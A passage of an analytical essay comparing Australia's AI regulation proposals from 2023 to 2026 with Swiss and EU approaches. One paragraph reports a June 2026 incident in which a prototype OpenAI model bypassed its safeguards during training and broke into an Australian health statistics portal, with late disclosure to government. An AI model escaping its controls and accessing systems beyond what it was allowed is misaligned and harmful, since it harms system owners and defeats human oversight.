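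The government committed only to "consider and consult on the case for" the guardrails, and only for high-risk uses. Husic wrote in *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* that they might include testing before and after release, information about a model's design and data, training for developers and deployers, and possibly certification. Law firms tended to read this as a decision to regulate. HSF Kramer's *Australian Government announces mandatory regulation for high risk AI* (2024) presented regulation as settled in its headline, but its text described a plan to consult. Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* concluded that the government would seek to regulate but had not chosen the legal form.

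| Subject | Joint submission, July 2023 | Interim response, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for industry | Co-designed mandatory codes | Voluntary standard now, mandatory guardrails under consideration |
| Legal form | Amend existing laws, no general AI act | Amendments or a new framework, undecided |
| Labelling AI-generated content | Expected across all sectors | Voluntary, with a focus on high-risk settings |
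| Information about models | Model cards required in government purchases of generative AI | Possible public reporting on data, capabilities and limitations |
| Government's own use | Procurement rules, model user duty, complaints to the Ombudsman | Policies, standards and guidance from a taskforce |
| Technical standards | Fund participation, including by non-profit groups | Consider ways to support Australian experts |
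| Bans | Ban or strongly restrict AI as main decision-maker in some settings | No ban among the listed actions |

The five and the government differed most over whether AI needed its own rules. The five had argued that faster production of misinformation did not make AI the right target for a law. The government thought the speed and scale of AI worsened some harms in ways that might require "an AI-specific response". It also wanted preventive duties on developers and deployers, whereas the five had relied mainly on fixing laws about particular harms. Both wanted binding rules in some form, but the government postponed them and started with a voluntary toolkit, the kind of instrument the five had trusted least.

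Nicholls is not known to have made a signed comment on the interim response or the guardrail proposals that followed. He is not among the more than 20 experts whose reactions Scimex published in September 2024. The lack of comment does not show whether he approved or was disappointed.

### The mandatory guardrails after January 2024

The government took a firmer position in September 2024. Its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails* called the current regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The paper proposed a definition of high-risk AI and ten guardrails, including managing data quality, testing and monitoring systems, keeping meaningful human control, informing users, and sharing information along the supply chain. The government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard at the same time, with nearly the same ten items, so that businesses could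 start early.

The department offered three ways to make the guardrails binding: write them into existing regulatory frameworks, pass a framework law to adapt those frameworks, or pass an AI act for the whole economy. The first was closest to the joint submission. Among the experts quoted by Scimex, the psychologist Michael Noetel complained that four weeks of consultation favoured well-funded technology companies. Shaanan Cohney, a computer scientist, expected companies to hire auditors to tick off such general requirements, and thought rules for particular industries would protect consumers better. The co-designed codes proposed in the joint submission might have met Cohney's objection, since regulators could have written a separate one for each industry.

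The government then abandoned the guardrails. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and regulators, with help from a new AI Safety Institute. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the institute would test and monitor AI and give regulators independent advice. Bello y Villarino and Fraser noted that the change coincided with the start of Donald Trump's second presidency, though they did not show that one caused the other. The government also scrapped its proposed advisory body of AI experts. Toby Walsh of UNSW, who had served on the temporary expert group, warned in early 2026 that the lack of guardrails put young people at risk of being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech".

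The plan adopted only half of the five's view. It relied mainly on existing laws to regulate AI, as they had proposed, but they had also called those laws inadequate and wanted parliament to amend them, with binding codes for the details. Most of those amendments had not passed when the plan was released. Bello y Villarino and Fraser found almost no test cases on AI in negligence, administrative, discrimination or consumer law, so businesses and victims had little guidance on how courts would apply them.

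In July 2026 the government returned to the subject. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* describes a speech of 15 July in which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI in his own department. A week later Fraser (2026) listed the safety priorities that ministers had just released, including a digital duty of care, more privacy reform, safety at work, surveillance pricing, and a framework for automated government decisions. The list deals with one problem at a time, as the five did, and two of its items, privacy and government decisions, were already in their submission.

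The government's plans changed again after a security breach. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and broke into an Australian health statistics portal. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff checked once a day. The delay is an extreme case of the information gap the five had described, because a regulator cannot respond to an incident that only the company knows about.

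On 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator and mandatory duties for companies that develop the most advanced, or "frontier", models. These companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that they would have to publish safety frameworks, and that the regulator could impose significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply.

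These duties would cover only companies developing frontier models, so they would not restore the 2024 guardrails, which were meant for anyone developing or deploying AI in a high-risk setting. A university that used AI to select students would probably have fallen under the guardrails, since education was on the suggested list of high-risk contexts, but the new duties would not apply to it. The duties also remained a plan, and EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation.

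## Australia compared with Switzerland, the European Union and other jurisdictions

In question 5, the department asked whether other countries had taken or considered measures that would suit Australia. The discussion paper had already sorted the main options, as Walsh explained in *How should Australia capitalise on AI while reducing its risks?* while the consultation was open. The United States relied on voluntary codes and standards. The United Kingdom wanted to give each sector's existing regulators more power. The European Union was preparing a general law, the AI Act, which would ban some uses, such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour), and allow other risky uses only after a safety audit. Walsh treated China as a separate category because it proposed security reviews of AI tools and political limits on what they could produce. He doubted that Australia would want that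 much state control.

The five authors instead pointed to Switzerland, writing in a short answer for the UNSW Allens Hub that Australia "could perhaps look to some of the thinking in Switzerland". They quoted one paragraph of a Swiss position paper, which rejects a general "AI law" and recommends a mixture of general and sector-specific rules, mainly through selective changes to existing laws. They added that this was similar to their own approach. They used the Swiss paper to support a view they had already reached in answer to question 1, and didn't compare Swiss law with EU law in any detail.

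### Who wrote the Swiss position paper

The document is the Digital Society Initiative's *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The initiative, which is part of the University of Zurich, paid for a three-day workshop in Balsthal, and sixteen people, most of them academics, wrote the document afterwards. Two of them, Anna Mätzener and Matthias Spielkamp, represented an advocacy group, according to AlgorithmWatch Switzerland's *Position Paper*, the web page that the five cite.

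The paper was never government policy. Three federal officials joined the workshop, but the paper lists them separately from its authors. The Swiss government had no settled approach when the five wrote in July 2023. The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, ordered an overview of the options only on 22 November 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from OFCOM, the Swiss communications office. The five's answer to question 5 is accurate on this point because it refers only to "thinking". Their list of main points is less precise. It refers to a Swiss "approach", so an official who read only the list could easily have assumed that Switzerland had adopted one.

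### What the Swiss authors proposed

The Swiss authors wrote about "algorithmic systems" instead of AI so that their proposals would cover any technology with the same effects. They also argued against copying the EU's detailed rules on risk management and data quality, because a general ban on discrimination would leave more freedom to companies that sell only in Switzerland. Swiss companies that sell in the EU have to obey EU law whatever Switzerland does.

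The two documents share a method, but they recommend different repairs.

| Subject | Swiss position paper, 2021 | Joint submission, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Existing law can cope in principle | Six amendments to the Privacy Act |
| Discrimination | A new equal treatment law covering private companies | Testing duties added to existing laws |
| Manipulation of consumers | Possible rights to withdraw from a contract | Gap caused by the lack of a ban on unfair trading |
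| Government systems | Possible public register of their uses | Procurement rules, testing and explanations |
| Mass biometric identification | Consider a ban or a moratorium | Technology-specific rules acceptable |
| Liability for damage | Update product liability law | Not discussed |

The differences mostly come from the state of each country's law. Swiss law generally prohibited discrimination only by the state, so the prohibition often didn't apply to banks or employers. Australia already had discrimination laws that applied to private employers, and the five wanted to make them work better. Australia's privacy law, however, was weaker than Switzerland's. Australia could usefully check each body of law for gaps, as Switzerland did, but the Swiss list would have been a poor guide to the gaps in Australian law.

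One Swiss idea would have added to the Australian debate. Once a person presented some initial evidence of discrimination, the company would have to prove that it had not relied on a protected characteristic such as sex. In the earlier hiring example, the employer could easily show that its system never used sex directly, so the rejected woman would win only if the court also treated career breaks as an indirect use of sex. She would therefore still benefit from the testing duty that the five proposed.

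The Swiss authors also wanted regulators to review the approval of products such as medical devices at appropriate stages if their software kept learning after sale. The joint submission has no equivalent safety proposal.

The Swiss paper is close to the EU on bans. Its two leading candidates for a ban are social scoring for access to basic resources and facial recognition that could enable mass surveillance in public spaces. The paper asks only that Switzerland examine whether to prohibit these uses, while AlgorithmWatch Switzerland's summary sees no apparent alternative to bans or moratoria.

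### What Switzerland decided in 2025 and 2026

Switzerland later chose something similar. On 12 February 2025 the Swiss government, the Federal Council, announced in *AI regulation* (2025) that it would ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and continue to regulate AI within sectors such as health and transport. Switzerland is a member of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. A minister, Albert Rösti, was to sign the treaty on 27 March, according to the Federal Council's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

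The Swiss government wants any legal changes to be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. This is close to what the sixteen authors recommended, so the five authors' 2023 reference looks better chosen now than it could have at the time.

The match is incomplete, though. OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 28 October, describes a draft act with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The government's 2025 list of main areas did not include risk assessment. If these rules apply across the economy, the result could somewhat resemble a small AI act. The government is also relying partly on voluntary measures. It has published a guide, with ready-made text, to help companies and trade associations write their own codes of conduct, which the five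 had advised against.

The Swiss approach is also untested. The Swiss government plans to consult the public on its draft in spring 2027, so the new rules do not yet protect anyone. Australia can study how Switzerland divides the work between general and sector laws, but cannot yet tell whether this makes people safer.

### Where the five found Australia behind

The department categorised countries by their AI policy, which left out some important differences in general law. The United States had the lightest approach of the three, but its consumer regulator, unlike Australia's, could act against unfair conduct that misled nobody. The Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and sabotaging their attempts to cancel. According to the five, it relied on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5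 billion to settle.

The American statute is general and long predates the internet, so the case supports the five's preference for general law. It also shows that a country can lag behind another that has no AI act. Australia's new ban on unfair trading should close much of this gap.

The five also compared Australian privacy law with other countries' and found it outdated. They noted that data protection law in some jurisdictions already limited how organisations could use personal information in AI, for instance by restricting the reuse of existing records to train a model. They wanted Australia's definition of personal information brought "into line with international best practice". Several of their other requests resemble the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also requires specific, informed and unambiguous consent, as well as impact assessments before high-risk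 uses of data.

Their evidence on insurance pricing also came from abroad. Firms tend to conceal how they use data to set prices, so the five relied on 2019 reports by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the EU's insurance authority. The reports gave some evidence that insurers in the EU, the UK and the US considered how much a customer was willing to pay. It is reasonable to suspect that Australian insurers did the same, but the reports don't establish it.

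The five also wanted Australia to move closer to the rest of the world on international standards. They noticed that the department's definition of AI differed from that of the International Organization for Standardization, which the department said it had drawn on. They wanted the government to support Standards Australia, the national standards body, in international negotiations. Officials could then issue guidance that a company following a particular standard had met a particular legal duty. A software exporter could do one set of tests for several countries, and Australia would not need to copy any other country's statute.

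### The case for matching the EU

Walsh thought the world had "missed the boat" on social media by noticing its harms too late, and that with AI there was still time. He observed that 17 countries outside Europe had privacy laws similar to the GDPR, and expected the AI Act to set a similar precedent. His points can support the conclusion that Australia should copy the act, though he did not say so himself. If many countries adopt European rules, a small economy that designs its own gains little and makes its citizens wait longer for protection.

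Imported systems strengthen this argument. Suppose a company sells the same hiring software in Germany and Australia. To sell it in Germany, the company must meet EU requirements on risk management and data quality, so giving Australians the same assurance would cost little more. Under the five's approach, the duty to test would fall mainly on the Australian employer, which may have no access to the training data and little influence over a foreign supplier. The Swiss objection about firms that sell only at home is fair, but an exemption or lighter duties for small suppliers could address much of it.

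The AI Act would still have been a poor substitute for the reforms the five wanted. The EU already had the GDPR and a ban on unfair commercial practices when it passed the Act. Had Australia copied only the AI Act, it would have had rules for high-risk AI, but its privacy and consumer laws would still have had the gaps the five had identified. Australia would have needed both kinds of reform to match European protection. This supports the five's view of what was most urgent, but it doesn't show that Australia should never have an AI act.

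The EU has since delayed the part of the act most relevant to this comparison. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028.

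A job applicant in Germany therefore can't yet rely on these duties either, so Australia is less far behind in practice than the date of the EU's law suggests. But the EU has binding duties with a starting date, whereas Australia dropped its proposed guardrails in the National AI Plan. The five predicted that a law built on a definition of AI would become outdated, and the EU's delay isn't evidence of that.

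The same amendment may even count against them, because legislators can evidently update a general AI law fairly quickly to deal with a new problem if they want to. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The European Commission proposed the amending regulation in November 2025, so the EU changed its act in about eight months. Australia's main privacy reforms have taken much longer.

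### Nicholls's 2026 paper on Australia's right to regulate

Nicholls returned to the comparison with other countries on 4 February 2026, this time as sole author. In *Australia's Right to Regulate Technology*, Nicholls (2026) argues that Australia has ample constitutional power to require digital platforms to hold a licence, mainly through the Commonwealth's powers over telecommunications, corporations and trade. The law could also cover a company's conduct overseas if that conduct affects Australians. He sees access to the Australian market as a privilege that depends on being safe and obeying the law.

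Nicholls compares Australia unfavourably with the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea, which he says already require platforms to register and impose binding duties on them in advance. Australia mostly enforces its general competition and consumer laws after the harm has happened, which he thinks leaves it "increasingly out of step with international best practice". He adds that these other economies are dynamic, which he says undermines the claim that such regulation is harmful or unworkable. His point about workability is fair, but his point about harm is weaker because the economies were dynamic before they passed these laws.

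The right to make rules does not guarantee that a foreign company will answer to them. Nicholls gives the example of the Australian privacy regulator's action against Meta over Cambridge Analytica, the firm that harvested Facebook users' data. The harm occurred in 2015 and the settlement came in 2024. In a later supplement, he suggested registration as a simpler first step than licensing. Each platform would still need an entity in Australia that people could sue and that had the money to pay.

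The emphasis here differs noticeably from that of the 2023 submission, in which Nicholls and his colleagues relied mainly on improving general laws and preferred Swiss ideas to the EU's. Here he considers enforcement of general laws inadequate for platforms and uses two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, as models. The positions are compatible because those laws regulate a type of business, whereas the AI Act regulates a technology. Nicholls says the issue is also critical for the deployment of AI, but his proposal concerns platforms, so it is not evidence that he now favours an Australian version of the AI Act.
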